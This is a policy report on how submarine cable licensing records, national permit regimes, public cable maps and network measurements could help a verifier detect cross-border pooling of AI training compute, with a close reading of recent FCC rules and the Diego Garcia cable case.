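| Every proposed owner, including those below 5 percent, with its share of the whole cable, of each segment, and of each US landing station and its SLTE | Yes |
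| States and foreign countries where the cable lands | Yes, with the city or locality |
| Number and length of segments, and where they branch | Yes |
| Fiber pairs and design capacity of each segment | Yes |
| Expected date of entry into service | Yes |
| Owner of each US landing station that the applicants do not own | Yes |
| Whether companies under a foreign adversary's control help to run the cable | Yes |
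| Exact coordinates or addresses of landing stations, beach manholes, SLTE, power equipment and control centers | No |
| Detailed route on the seabed | No |
| Cybersecurity and physical security plan | No, and the FCC sees it only on request |

An applicant can also ask the FCC to keep other items confidential. The applicant can first file a general description of the locations, then file the exact ones at least 90 days before construction. The FCC gives public notice of the second filing, so outsiders learn that construction is approaching but not exactly where.

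These requirements took effect on July 8, 2026, a few days after the FCC accepted the BICS application, so the application presumably follows the older, shorter list.

Cable companies argued that exact cable positions were commercially sensitive and could help a saboteur, and the FCC agreed to withhold them from the public. It also dropped a rule that gave applicants 30 days to answer any member of the public who wrote to ask where and when they would build. The government's own records improved, however, because the FCC told existing licensees to submit full route lists within 60 days of the new rules taking effect. An industry coalition wanted to limit the lists to US territorial waters, but the FCC required the whole underwater route.

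### The August 2025 order

Most of the current rules come from an order that the FCC (2025) adopted on August 7, 2025, its first full revision of the cable rules since 2001. The order begins by defining a submarine cable system as everything from the SLTE at one end to the SLTE at the other, wherever the SLTE is located. This settles where a cable ends, which is less obvious now that the SLTE is often in an inland data center.

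Microsoft and the North American Submarine Cable Association wanted the licensed system to end at the optical distribution frame, the panel where the undersea fiber meets other equipment. They argued that submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE) belongs as much to the land network as to the cable. The FCC answered that the cable ends at the SLTE because only the SLTE converts the cable's signals into signals for the land network. The FCC's definition is better for a verifier because, under the narrower one, the licensed system could have stopped at the beach, and the government would have had less reason to ask about equipment inside a data center.

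Under the order, the FCC also presumes that an applicant is unqualified if a "foreign adversary" owns it, controls it or has jurisdiction over it. The FCC uses the Commerce Department's list of adversaries, which at the time named China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Nicolás Maduro's government in Venezuela. A 10 percent stake can count as control. To overcome the presumption, the applicant needs "clear and convincing" evidence that it falls outside the definition, that the license poses no security risk, or that the benefits to national security substantially outweigh the risks.

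A similar presumption applies to any new cable landing in one of those countries, whoever owns it. So even before a US–China agreement on AI, hardly any new direct cables between the two countries could get a US license. Pooling between them would have to use older cables or pass through a third country, and the license for a cable to that third country would not show the traffic's final destination.

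Another condition, from 2025, bars a licensee from signing or extending an IRU or capacity lease that would let a company under a foreign adversary's control install, own or manage SLTE on a cable landing in the United States. The condition does not stop such a company from buying ordinary service over equipment that someone else runs.

The FCC first proposed that all licensees update their information every three years. It explained that outside of sales, renewals and a few notifications, it normally receives no new information during a 25-year license, so what it has on foreign-owned licensees is probably incomplete or out of date. After companies objected to the burden, the FCC instead required annual reports from a smaller group. This group consists mainly of licensees controlled by a foreign adversary and licensees whose cable lands in a foreign adversary country. It also includes companies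 on the Covered List, the FCC's list of equipment and services that US agencies consider an unacceptable security risk. Each report repeats most of what an application contains, with information no more than 30 days old. The first reports are due within six months of the rules taking effect, by early January 2027. Files on other licensees, including nearly all American, European and Japanese owners, may still go many years without an update.

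The order also includes a one-time survey, partly because the FCC does not know how many companies own SLTE on the cables it has licensed. Each fiber needs at least one set, but a company that leases an unlit pair can install its own SLTE and resell part of the light spectrum to others, who add theirs. Team Telecom had warned that a company with its own SLTE could have a connection "comparable to operating their own communications cable" without a license or any security review. Team Telecom was concerned about Chinese state companies, but the same arrangement would suit a company that wanted a private link between two AI sites. The survey will also ask which cables and licensees still exist, because the FCC believes some licensed cables never entered service and some licensees are bankrupt or gone.

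### The June 2026 order

In August 2025 the FCC declined to license SLTE owners until it had learned more from the survey. On June 25, 2026, before carrying out the survey, it adopted a second order that licenses them, and it released the text on June 30. The draft it published on June 4, *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (FCC, 2026), explains its reasoning most fully. The July 27 Federal Register summary of the adopted order (FCC, 2026) matches the draft on the blanket license, the new reports and the ten security standards. The finer details below come from the draft.

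The legal argument depends on the word "operate" in the 1921 act. SLTE turns a glass fiber into a working communications link, so the FCC concluded that anyone who operates SLTE operates the cable. It then gave a blanket license to present and future SLTE owners and operators who have no cable license of their own, except companies that would fail the foreign-adversary or character tests. License holders must make a cybersecurity plan, follow some of the standard conditions and file annual reports on their capacity. If a foreign adversary already controls an SLTE owner when the rules take effect, that owner must also file a special yearly report.

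A blanket license requires no application, so there is no file listing the holder's name, the landing points and the shares. A verifier would learn who owns the SLTE only from the owners' later reports and the survey, and the public may see little of either.

The draft would also require licensees to tell the FCC when an address or coordinate in their file changes. This could be one of the more useful duties, because the file would then show that an owner had moved its SLTE from a beach station to a data center. The new address would normally be confidential, so the benefit would go to US agencies.

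Under the order, the FCC will normally not refer an application to Team Telecom if the applicant meets ten standards. In the draft, the applicant must be a repeat applicant with a mitigation agreement and a clean record. No foreign adversary may own even a small share of the cable, lend money for it, or have a strategic partnership that affects it. No senior official may be in a foreign adversary country or under its control. The cable must not connect to a foreign adversary's cable. The applicant must bar its customers from making capacity deals with companies under a foreign adversary's control, and must report IRUs and leases when service begins and every year afterward. The remaining standards cover cybersecurity, incident reporting, control of access to equipment, and outside audits, with loss of the license as a possible penalty.

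The repeat-applicant standard favors companies that repeatedly build cables, including the hyperscalers, which also own many of the world's AI chips. Under a compute cap, the companies most able to pool compute would be the most likely to skip the security review. However, they would have to give the FCC a yearly list of their leases, which is closer to what a verifier needs than anything in Team Telecom's review of foreign ownership.

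Several of these rules took effect late because the White House budget office must first approve new paperwork requirements. The FCC's *Office of International Affairs Announces Effective Date of Submarine Cable License Rules* (2026) gives the date for the delayed 2025 rules, and its *Office of International Affairs Announces the Effective Date* (2026) covers the second order.

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
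| 2025 definition of a cable system; presumptions against foreign-adversary applicants and landings | In force since November 26, 2025 |
| 2025 contents of applications; filings about changes and sales; annual report for some licensees | In force since July 8, 2026 |
| 2025 survey of SLTE owners | Not complete in August 2026 |
| 2026 definitions and one addition to the general requirements | In force since September 25, 2026 |
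| 2026 changes to who must hold a license, to the standard conditions and to the processing of applications | Delayed with no date as of the July 2026 notice |

The last row covers most of what is new in the second order. The 2025 versions apply until those parts take effect. The exemption from Team Telecom review and the duty to report new addresses are probably not yet in effect.

### The dispute over who should watch the equipment owners

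INCOMPAS, a trade association for internet companies and smaller network operators, praised the August 2025 order on the day the FCC adopted it (INCOMPAS, 2025). But a year later, when the FCC sought comments on further conditions for cable licensees and SLTE owners, INCOMPAS (2026) asked it to add none until the survey was complete. It also asked the FCC to clarify who the blanket license covers and to avoid regulating the same thing twice. It objected mainly to making cable licensees police whether SLTE owners and operators comply with the rules.

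That objection has a practical basis. A cable owner knows which company leased a fiber pair, but it may not know who that company's customers are, or whose equipment is in a data center 100 km inland. The FCC partly acknowledged this in 2025, when it allowed licensees that could not find all the answers for the survey to certify that their information was accurate to the best of their knowledge and explain what was missing. If a licensee becomes responsible for equipment it can't see, it will probably protect itself with contract clauses, and a verifier would learn very little from those.

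Much of the industry opposed SLTE licensing, including Microsoft and the North American Submarine Cable Association. Some companies and associations suggested that equipment owners register with or notify the FCC instead. Within the government, the Department of Homeland Security supported licensing, while the draft lists the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecoms policy, among those who offered alternatives.

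On the other side, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute that takes a hard line on China, and the AI company Anthropic supported licensing SLTE owners. In the earlier round, FDD had urged the FCC to prohibit any entity under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, direction or control from owning a cable connected to the United States. The FCC did not go that far. New applicants can try to rebut the presumption, and existing licensees keep their licenses and file a yearly report.

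INCOMPAS is right that the FCC wrote duties for a group of companies before counting them. But its opponents are right that there was a gap, because a company with its own SLTE on a leased pair has nearly everything a cable owner has, and until 2026 it could operate without the FCC knowing its name. For a verifier, the difference between licensing and registration is small, since either would do if it produced an up-to-date list of who runs the equipment at each end of each pair. A blanket license without the reports would be less useful than a plain register.

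### What a verifier can use

A license file lists dates, the cable's owners and their shares, and the landing city on each side of the sea. If a company had reached its cap in the United States and had a partner with spare chips in Spain, a verifier could use the files to see which cables run between the two countries and whether the company or its parent owns part of one. The files would also give the number of fiber pairs and the design capacity.

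Those capacity figures rarely rule out a training link, since training even a trillion-parameter model with synchronization at every step needs only a fraction of one fiber pair. They are more useful for the largest runs. A pool on the scale of Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design might need a dozen new Atlantic cables, and each one landing in the United States would require its own application, public notice and construction filing, so the project would be publicly visible. A pool that uses late updates or a low-communication method could fit on existing cables, and its owner might have nothing to file. New landing points, owners and connections are among the changes that require a new license filing, but installing equipment on unlit fiber is not.

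Applicants do not have to say what the traffic will be used for. They state whether they will offer service to the public as a common carrier and explain why the cable is in the public interest, usually by citing the added capacity. An applicant could answer every question truthfully and later use a fiber pair only to carry training gradients.

Some files also describe cables that never opened. A missing file does not prove that no cable exists, because the FCC has a procedure for giving temporary permission to someone who has been operating a cable without a license. The 2026 filing rules offer a partial check. According to the FCC's *Office of International Affairs Provides Filing Instructions for New Submarine Cable Rules* (2026), each licensee had to put a letter in the file of each of its cables by September 8, promising not to add equipment from the Covered List. Companies on the list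 were exempt. If any other licensee's letter is missing, the licensee may have closed or stopped paying attention to its filings, and a verifier would know to look elsewhere for the cable's real operator.

The address of the SLTE is the most useful item for locating a suspect site, because on newer cables it may be that of a data center. The public cannot see it, but the FCC may share it with other federal agencies that need it. American officials checking a suspected link could therefore follow the undersea part of the route to a particular building, while a foreign government or an international inspectorate would get only the name of a town unless the United States shared more.

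## The law of the sea and landing permits in other countries

A cable that never touches the United States normally needs no FCC license, so a verifier checking a link between the Gulf and Southeast Asia has to rely on other governments. No world body licenses undersea cables. The rules come from one treaty, which mostly protects the freedom to lay cables, and from the laws of each country where a cable comes ashore.

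### Free to lay, but not free to land

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, or UNCLOS (United Nations, 1982), the law that applies to a cable depends on where it lies (Davenport, 2010). In the 12-nautical-mile territorial sea, the coastal state is sovereign, much as it is on land. In the exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles (370 km), it has rights over resources such as fish, oil and wind. It has similar rights over its continental shelf, the seabed beyond the territorial sea. The high seas lie beyond all national zones.

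Article 87 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lists laying submarine cables among the freedoms of the high seas, along with navigation and fishing. Article 112 gives every state the same right on the deep seabed beyond the continental shelf. *Submarine Cables*, from the US ocean agency NOAA, explains that Article 58 extends the freedom to other countries' economic zones. Article 79 bars a coastal state from impeding the laying or repair of cables on its continental shelf, except through reasonable measures to explore the shelf, use its resources and control pollution from pipelines.

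These freedoms exist because a coastal state's rights outside its territorial sea mainly concern resources, and a cable takes none. No state may claim sovereignty over the high seas, so no state could issue a permit there. Article 79 requires the coastal state's consent to a pipeline's course because pipelines can leak, but it does not require consent to a cable's course.

A cable has to enter a country's territory to land there, and Article 79 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea preserves the coastal state's right to set conditions for cables that enter its territory or territorial sea. A government can therefore refuse a landing, or require the names of the owners before allowing it. For a simple cable between two countries, usually only those two governments have a clear right to ask for the names.

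A Brazilian law of 1993, included in the International Law Association's list of national laws, requires the government's consent to the course of cables and pipelines on Brazil's continental shelf. India and China have similar rules. *Coastal State Rights and the Freedom of the Laying of Submarine Cables* describes a growing trend among coastal states to exceed their powers under UNCLOS in this way. The trend is bad for cable companies, but it could help a verifier, since each extra consent creates another government file.

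### Why there is no international register

No article of UNCLOS requires anyone to register a cable, but Article 94 obliges each state to keep a register of ships flying its flag, and Articles 16 and 84 oblige coastal states to deposit charts or coordinates of certain sea boundaries with the UN Secretary-General. Unlike a cable, a ship has a nationality, so one state is responsible for it. The freedom to lay cables belongs to states, but *High Seas Freedom to Lay Submarine Cables* notes that private companies from several countries often own and operate them.

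Articles 113 to 115 of UNCLOS cover damage to submarine cables. States must make it an offense to break a high-seas cable deliberately or through culpable negligence. A cable owner who damages someone else's cable while laying or repairing its own must pay for the repair. A ship's owner who sacrifices an anchor or a net to avoid harming a cable can claim compensation from the cable's owner. These rules work only if people can find out where cables lie and who owns them, but UNCLOS does not make anyone responsible for collecting that information.

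A new agreement could fill the gap without changing UNCLOS. Countries that accepted a compute cap could require cables to be listed in a shared register before landing, which Article 79 already leaves them free to do. They could not require this of a cable that only crosses their economic zones or one that joins two countries outside the agreement.

### Eight jurisdictions compared

The table covers eight countries that host large AI sites or want to. It separates permission to run a telecoms link from permission to use the seabed, because different authorities usually grant them. The last four columns cover only public information, which may be much less than the government holds. "Unknown" means the item may or may not be public.

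| Country | Telecoms authority and law | Seabed or coastal authority and law | Application public? | Owners public? | Route public? | Capacity public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Ofcom; Communications Act 2003 (general authorization, no individual license) | Marine Management Organisation in England, other bodies elsewhere; Marine and Coastal Access Act 2009 | Yes, seabed | Applicant | Yes, in territorial waters | Not required |
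| Ireland | ComReg; general authorization under EU-based rules | Maritime Area Regulatory Authority and planning authorities; Maritime Area Planning Act 2021 | Yes, seabed | Applicant | Yes, in Irish waters | Not required |
| Singapore | Infocomm Media Development Authority; Telecommunications Act 1999 | Maritime and Port Authority; its 1996 act | Unknown | License holders | Work areas, in notices to ships | Unknown |
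| Malaysia | Communications and Multimedia Commission; Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | Federal government; Exclusive Economic Zone Act 1984 (near-shore authority unknown) | Unknown | License holders | Unknown | Unknown |
| India | Department of Telecommunications; Indian Telegraph Act 1885, giving way to the Telecommunications Act 2023 | Environment ministry and state coastal authorities; Coastal Regulation Zone Notification 2019 | Yes, coastal; telecoms unknown | Applicant | Yes, near the shore | National totals |
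| Japan | Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications; Telecommunications Business Act 1984 | Prefectures, under local rules | Unknown | Registered carriers | Protected zones near the shore | Unknown |
| United Arab Emirates | Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority; Federal Decree-Law No. 3 of 2003 | Unknown | Unknown | License holders | Unknown | Unknown |
| China | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; Telecommunications Regulations 2000 | Ministry of Natural Resources; 1989 provisions on laying cables and pipelines | Unknown | Yes in law, practice unknown | End points in law, practice unknown | Unknown |

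Seabed permits generally make more information public than telecoms licenses do. Environmental and planning laws usually let the public comment on a project, so the authority has to disclose its planned location. A telecoms license concerns the company that holds it. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, an outsider can find out which companies have licenses without learning which cables they have landed.

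The law of the sea shapes British cable permits. Under the 2009 act, a telecoms cable needs no marine license for the stretch beyond territorial waters. If a cable extends beyond territorial waters, the authority must license the stretch inside them, although it can attach conditions. The authority keeps a public register of applications and licenses but can leave out details that would harm national security or commercial confidentiality. The register describes work on the seabed, and the act does not require applicants to state how many fiber pairs a cable has or who will use them.

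India's telecoms regulator has gone further in publishing capacity data, but only as a total. It reported that 17 international cables landed in the country at the end of 2022, with about 139 terabits per second of lit capacity. That is useful background on the market, but a new link with a few wavelengths would be too small to detect in the total.

Chinese rules from 2004 require cable owners to file their routes and require the maritime authorities to publish a yearly notice with each cable's owner, purpose, length and end points. The rules do not cover military cables. If the authorities published complete notices every year, which a verifier would have to check, China would disclose more about existing cables than several of the other countries in the table.

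None of the eight clearly requires publication of each cable's design capacity and number of fiber pairs, which the FCC now requires for new applications in the United States.

### The European Union's map

*Commission Recommendation (EU) 2024/779* encouraged member states to map their undersea cables and help the European Commission combine the results, with an update at least once a year. The map was to include each cable's available and potential capacity, its technical characteristics, and who owns and controls it. The recommendation's definition of cable infrastructure also covers the land route from the beach to a landing station or data center, where a training link would be hardest to follow.

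The recommendation is not binding. It suggests that states ask companies for missing information while protecting commercial secrets, and it allows states to share only "non-sensitive" mapping information with the offices that help builders find existing infrastructure.

An expert group of national officials and the EU's cybersecurity agency took on the work. The European Commission's *Security and Resilience of EU Submarine Cable Infrastructures* (2025) presented the first results in October 2025. According to its annex, two consulting firms built a mapping tool that covers almost 300 cables. Member states can use the tool but the public cannot, and the report gives only summary figures and simple maps.

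The consultants started from a commercial database, their own industry knowledge and cable owners' announcements, then checked the results against four public or commercial maps and lists. They used no sensitive information, so an outsider with time and a few subscriptions could rebuild most of this version. It does not contain the confidential data that the recommendation had in mind, especially on ownership and control, which would be more useful to a verifier.

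The annex counts 236 working cables in and around Europe in April 2025. Of these, 200 land in a member state, and half of those connect the EU with other countries. The capacity analysis mostly leaves out cables without repeaters, partly because the characteristics of most of them are not public. These short cables would suit a pool across a strait, so the EU's capacity figures are weakest where pooling would be technically easiest.

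The same report shows why counting only big new cables would be a mistake. The 33 newest cables have nearly three-quarters of the EU's 3,755 terabits per second of capacity, while the 89 oldest have 83 terabits per second in total, an average of just under one each. A cable of that size could not carry the trillion-parameter example with an exchange at every step, but with an exchange every 24 steps the example would use less than 10 percent of the cable's capacity.

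National law is uneven too. Sixteen of the 27 governments answered the expert group's questionnaire in 2024, and only five of those sixteen had laws specifically on submarine cables. Thirteen divided responsibility among several authorities, so a verifier asking one of them about a cable might need answers from a telecoms regulator, a maritime agency and a security ministry.

The Cable Security Toolbox from the European Commission (2026) includes a proposed list of projects for public support, covering areas where companies could build or upgrade cables, repair capacity, and fiber sensors that detect threats. The list gives early notice of some new routes. It is less likely to include cables that large technology companies fund themselves, because the recommendation reserves the list for connections that private investment alone would not provide.

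### A cable between two countries that publish little

Suppose a company lays a cable from Fujairah, on the eastern coast of the United Arab Emirates, to Penang in Malaysia. The cable is about as long as one that crosses the Atlantic. Land fiber connects one end to AI data centers near Abu Dhabi and the other to data centers in Johor, in southern Malaysia. An outsider using only official sources could take the following steps.

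1. The regulators' lists of licensed companies give the likely landing partners at each end. The list is short in the Emirates, where two carriers dominate the market. This narrows the search but does not establish that a cable exists.
2. The cable probably crosses the economic zones of Oman, India, Sri Lanka and Indonesia. UNCLOS entitles the company to lay it there without a permit. India's Maritime Zones Act of 1976, however, requires the government's consent to the course of a cable on India's continental shelf, so an Indian file may exist, though perhaps not in public.
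3. A cable ship moves slowly and cannot easily turn aside, so maritime authorities broadcast warnings to other vessels. These often give the ship's name, the dates and a series of positions. Someone who saved them for several months could reconstruct much of the route, but the warnings expire, and a person who started looking a year later might miss them.
4. Nautical charts may later show the cable near each coast, where anchors and fishing nets are a danger. They seldom identify the owner and do not give the capacity.
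5. FCC files would mention the new cable if it joined one that the FCC had licensed.

At the end, the outsider might know that a particular ship laid a cable between two stretches of coast during a certain season, and might have a good guess about the landing partners. The outsider still wouldn't know the number of fiber pairs, the owners' shares, which companies lease capacity, or which buildings the traffic ends in. This is enough evidence to question the two governments, but far too little to accuse anyone of pooling.

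A shorter cable would be harder to find. A ship can cross a narrow strait in days, so there would be fewer warnings, and the company might use a small local vessel.

### How one open end reveals a cable

Every cable has at least two ends, and each end needs a government's consent to come ashore. If one government publishes its file, the cable is no longer secret, even if the others want it to be. A verifier therefore does not need every country to publish its files.

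The eight countries in the table and the United States make 36 possible pairs. The United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and India normally publish a file on at least part of a new international cable, so a secret new cable is plausible only between two of the other five countries, which make ten pairs. If China's yearly notices proved complete, that number would fall to six.

The ten remaining pairs matter more than their number suggests because they include routes among the Gulf, Southeast Asia and China. A company that wanted to avoid attention could choose one of them. But a long cable is expensive, and its owner usually wants more customers along the way. For example, a branch to India on the route from Fujairah to Penang would earn money but also require an application to India as a coastal state.

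How much a public permit file reveals about a cable depends on the type of permit. Applicants for an American license must provide information about the whole cable, whereas a British marine license covers the stretch near the shore. The British file might identify the foreign landing point only because the applicant mentioned it in a supporting document. An older cable may predate the public records, and either government can withhold a file on security grounds.

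Traffic can also pass through a third country. Most data between Ireland and the rest of the EU goes through the United Kingdom, according to the European Commission. Similarly, a company could join two cables in India to connect the Emirates with Singapore. Both cables might appear in Indian files, but neither file would show that one company was using them as a single link. Land links have the same problem, and their permits are often issued locally.

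### Secrecy as protection against sabotage

Governments that withhold cable records usually say they are guarding against sabotage. The EU's expert group lists the public availability of exact positions for cables, depots and landing stations as a vulnerability, because it makes them easier to target. The group also did not publish its ratings of the likelihood and impact of different attacks. Because ordinary security concerns can explain the secrecy, a missing record is poor evidence that a country is hiding an AI link.

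The danger is real, but keeping cable registers secret protects against only some of it. The European Commission reports that NATO found Russia "actively mapping" its opponents' undersea infrastructure in 2023. A navy that can survey the seabed does not need a public register to find cables, though a smaller group with a hired boat might.

Most cable damage is accidental, and publishing cable positions helps prevent it because fishing crews and ships' captains can avoid a cable only if they know roughly where it is. Faults in European waters fell from 56 in 2020 to 41 in 2024. The Commission credits better education of fishing crews, improved cable design and installation, and the retirement of two badly buried cables in shallow water. The figures do not separate these causes, so they give only modest support to the case for publishing positions.

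A government can publish the information a verifier mainly wants (the landing towns, owners, number of fiber pairs and date of service) without publishing a detailed route, whose coordinates are mainly what a saboteur wants. The American rules already divide the information in roughly this way.

The address of the SLTE is harder to handle because it would be as useful to an attacker as to a verifier. Governments could keep it off the public register and give it to inspectors in confidence. There is a precedent in the EU's recommendation, which already allows member states to involve non-EU countries case by case in their confidential exchanges on cables. However, the recommendation is meant to protect cables and gives an AI inspectorate no right to the data.

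## Public maps and lists of cables

Many governments hold permit files and some do not make them public, so most people who want to know which cables join two countries start with a map. The best known is TeleGeography's free online Submarine Cable Map. TeleGeography's *Submarine Cable Frequently Asked Questions* explains how the firm makes it. SubTel Forum's *Submarine Telecoms Cable Almanac* describes individual systems in more detail, and SubTel Forum also runs an online map. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, maps both land networks and undersea cables. Government hydrographic offices mark cables on nautical charts, and cable companies help produce simpler charts for fishing crews.

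| Record | Who supplies the data | What it gives | Routes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleGeography map | The firm's analysts, with corrections from the public | Name, owners, landing points, supplier, length, date of service, website | Stylized | Capacity and fiber pairs, which only subscribers see |
| SubTel Forum almanac | The publisher's analysts, from public disclosures and industry interviews | Owners, landing points, supplier, installer, length, date of service, design capacity, fiber pairs, cost | Drawn by the publisher | Whatever the owners have not disclosed |
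| ITU map | TeleGeography for undersea cables, network operators for land | Undersea cables, land fiber, microwave links, satellite stations | Stylized at sea | Land networks that operators have not cleared for publication |
| Nautical charts | Hydrographic offices, using positions from cable owners | Position | Close to the real ones | Usually the owner, always the capacity |
| Fishing charts | Cable owners, through industry groups | Position, name, emergency contact | Close to the real ones | Capacity, and most of the deep ocean |

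### Who makes the maps

TeleGeography's designers draw the routes in Adobe Illustrator and attach coordinates to the drawing. They arrange the lines so that viewers can tell neighboring cables apart. Visitors can search the map by country, landing point, supplier or year, but not by owner, so finding every cable a company owns means clicking through them or using another list. The firm also asks operators each year for their lit and potential capacity and number of fiber pairs, but it sells those figures.

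Miller (2018), in *How Does a TeleGeography Map Come Together?*, invited readers to download TeleGeography's raw data, but the company has since withdrawn it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calypso's Voyage*, found no free copy newer than 2022 and had to sign a contract for current data. A verifier could do the same, and the contract would probably be one of its smaller expenses.

The almanac is the best free source for design capacity and fiber pairs, where owners have disclosed them. *Submarine cable database 1H 2026* (Sherrington and Langham, 2026), a commercial list from the consultancy Analysys Mason, includes the data centers associated with each cable. That field could help a verifier more than capacity, since it may show where the traffic ends.

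ITU's *Interactive Transmission Map* takes its undersea cables from TeleGeography, as does *Global submarine cable systems* (2025), a web page of the International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC), the cable industry's main international body. Finding a cable in all three sources is therefore no more convincing than finding it in one. ITU collected the land networks itself by asking operators, and found that only 25 to 40 percent of the data was already public. The public version of its map shows only networks cleared for publication, so a gap in land fiber inland from a cable landing may just mean that an operator refused permission.

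Nautical charts mark cables to keep anchors off them, so the positions have to be right. Qiu (2026), in *The subsea paradox*, compares the commercial online maps to subway maps, which show correctly what connects to what but not where the tunnels run. Real positions are in the owners' private route lists, official charts and documents attached to permit applications. Qiu wants a free world map of actual routes and complains that the chart data is only accessible through expensive shipboard equipment. That is true of many countries, though NOAA gives its electronic charts away.

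Charts can also confirm a landing site that a government will not discuss. An article on the Australian website Pearls and Irritations, *US military pays $300M to divert Australian communication cable through Diego-Garcia*, used them to show that a site linked to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, is at one of the few points in Oman where cables come ashore. Because charts concentrate on coastal waters, they are better for finding the two ends of a cable than for tracing the route between them.

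Fishing charts cover even less water but are easier to use. In Britain, the seafood industry body Seafish and the European Subsea Cables Association publish free files that crews load into their chart plotters. The files give each cable's name and a phone number to call if fishing gear snags on it, which can help identify the cable's operator.

### Why the counts differ

The ICPC counted about 450 cable systems totaling more than 1.5 million km, as Hill reported in *FCC aims to boost subsea cable development* in August 2025. TeleGeography's numbers are much higher. Its map had 709 systems in September 2026 (607 in service and 102 planned), according to *How Many Submarine Cables Are There, Anyway?* (Burdette, 2026). In February 2025 it had 570 in service and 81 planned. SubTel Forum's *Global Outlook* mentions datasets of more than 550 systems, and the Analysys Mason list has over 750 entries.

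The counts differ partly because some lists include planned cables, which may never be built. They also depend on whether the unit is a system, a crossing or a segment. A system can have several branches, and some cross an ocean more than once. In Burdette's Atlantic example, 14 systems in service make 18 crossings because some, such as Vodafone's Apollo, cross twice. Wang and colleagues put the world total at about 7,500 segments. TeleGeography's count also rises when its analysts search more thoroughly, so the 37 systems it added to the in-service total between early 2025 and September 2026 were not all newly built.

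TeleGeography and the ICPC both put the total length of cables in service at more than 1.5 million km, although TeleGeography counts about 150 more cables. If both totals are about right, most of the extra cables must be short, so a verifier looking for a pool across a strait should prefer the lists that include more cables.

Even the longer lists exclude some cables. TeleGeography leaves out cables used only for power transmission, research networks or private government purposes, and it removes retired cables from its online map. A cable that a state built to connect its own AI sites could therefore be missing from the map under the firm's normal rules, even if the state did not try to hide it. TeleGeography also says it is following dozens of planned projects that are not yet public.

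### Checking the maps against network measurements

Researchers have tested the maps with traceroutes. A traceroute sends test packets toward a distant computer and records the routers that answer along the way and the delay to each. If two consecutive routers are in Lisbon and New York, the packets crossed the Atlantic, and researchers must then work out which cable the packets took.

*Nautilus* (2023) used more than 200 million traceroutes, collected over two weeks in March 2022. It estimated each router's location from eleven databases, looked for landing points within 500 km (or 1,000 km if needed) and scored the candidate cables. Location and distance made up 90 percent of the score. Ownership made up only 10 percent, partly because ownership data on TeleGeography's map is incomplete and most networks lease capacity instead of owning cables.

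This procedure assigned at least one link to 91 percent of the 448 active cables. To measure the error rate, the researchers picked pairs of measurement points close to the two ends of a known cable and got 328 usable links. The top guess was right for 77 percent. For another 19 percent, the right cable was further down the list, and for 4 percent it was missing. Conditions were favorable because the measurement points were near the coast and belonged to companies that owned the cable. Wang and colleagues later found that *Nautilus* could not place about a quarter of the links in their test set because the routers were too far inland.

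A better test came in January 2022, when an airstrike on a landing point in Yemen cut two cables for four days. *Nautilus* had assigned 106 active links to those cables. Five of those links still worked during the outage, and 93 worked after the repair.

Wang and colleagues improved the method by adding TeleGeography's paid data on which companies own or lease capacity on each cable. They showed 66 of their matches to people who operate or work with the cables, who confirmed 56 and declined to comment on the other ten. But the method makes a match only when several kinds of evidence agree, and it matched just 65 percent of the paths for traffic leaving South Africa.

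The same team checked the drawn routes against 14 real ones that the network operator Arelion had published. The worst case was a Pacific system of about 20,000 km, where the lengths differed by 1,504 km, or 7.5 percent. That is about 15 milliseconds of round-trip delay, so the map is accurate enough to estimate whether a route is fast enough for training, but not to locate the cable on the seabed.

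One public cable database was missing a route between Tokyo and London. Traffic between the two cities was making the round trip in about 200 milliseconds, but the speed of light in glass meant that every undersea route on record needed at least 260. The missing route turned out to be a land cable across Russia. Timing measurements like these can prove that an unlisted link exists, but only if someone can send packets over it.

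A verifier could do that by renting ordinary cloud machines in two countries. In *On the Impact of Submarine Cable Deployments on Multi-cloud Network Latencies*, Colton, Durairajan and colleagues measured delays between 26 regions of Amazon, Google and Microsoft in 2019 and again in 2022. The largest drop was about 221 milliseconds, between Frankfurt and Mumbai. They looked on TeleGeography's map for cables that had opened between the two measurements and checked their explanations with cable operators. A drop with no matching cable would deserve a closer look, although a cloud company can also cut delay by changing how it routes traffic.

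Coverage is the weak point. Weaver, Veitch and colleagues, in *Monitoring Latency on Submarine Cables*, catalogued over 350 systems but could monitor only 32 of them using an existing public network of measurement points. *Disjoint in Name Only* (2026), an audit of whether supposedly separate internet routes really are separate, concluded that public data can show that two networks share a region or a landing zone but cannot show the exact path. It recommended using such data to decide which carriers to ask for proof.

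Even if measurements covered the whole public internet, they would miss the most likely kind of training link, a leased wavelength or an unlit fiber pair joining two AI sites. The sites would have their own routers at each end, which need not respond to outside test packets. The measurements can help a verifier establish that a cable is in service, but they would not reveal private traffic on it.

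### The cable to Diego Garcia

The best documented case of a hidden link is a branch to Diego Garcia, a British island in the Indian Ocean with a US naval base. In 2020 the American manufacturer SubCom announced that it would lay a $300 million commercial cable from Australia to Oman for SUBCO, an Australian company. According to Brock (2023), in *Inside the Subsea Cable Firm Secretly Helping America Take On China*, a Reuters investigation, the Pentagon paid about a third of the cost on condition that the cable included a branch to the island. In its headline, Pearls and Irritations apparently gave the price of the whole cable, $300 million, as the military's payment. None of the companies mentioned the branch in public.

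The main cable was public. It had a name, an owner and published landing points, and Australia's prime minister opened it in October 2022. This public project explained why a cable ship was in that part of the ocean and who was paying for it, which helped conceal the branch. However, some people in the industry doubted that the route made commercial sense, since Australian carriers already had several cables toward the Middle East.

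The secret leaked almost at once. On February 9, 2022, the base commander told the island's radio listeners that fiber optics were coming and that they could see the cable-laying ship offshore. The navy station posted the recording on Facebook. The ship, the *CS Dependable*, was broadcasting its position, and people who follow ships online noticed it loitering near the island. A May 2023 copy of Wikipedia's *Oman Australia Cable* mentioned their suspicion of an undisclosed branch but still listed only Perth, the Cocos Islands and Muscat as landing points.

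Reuters then compared ship-tracking data with satellite images, and four people with direct knowledge described the operation and its code name, "Big Wave". The US Pacific Fleet confirmed that the cable existed when Reuters presented its findings. The story appeared in July 2023, about 17 months after the ship had arrived.

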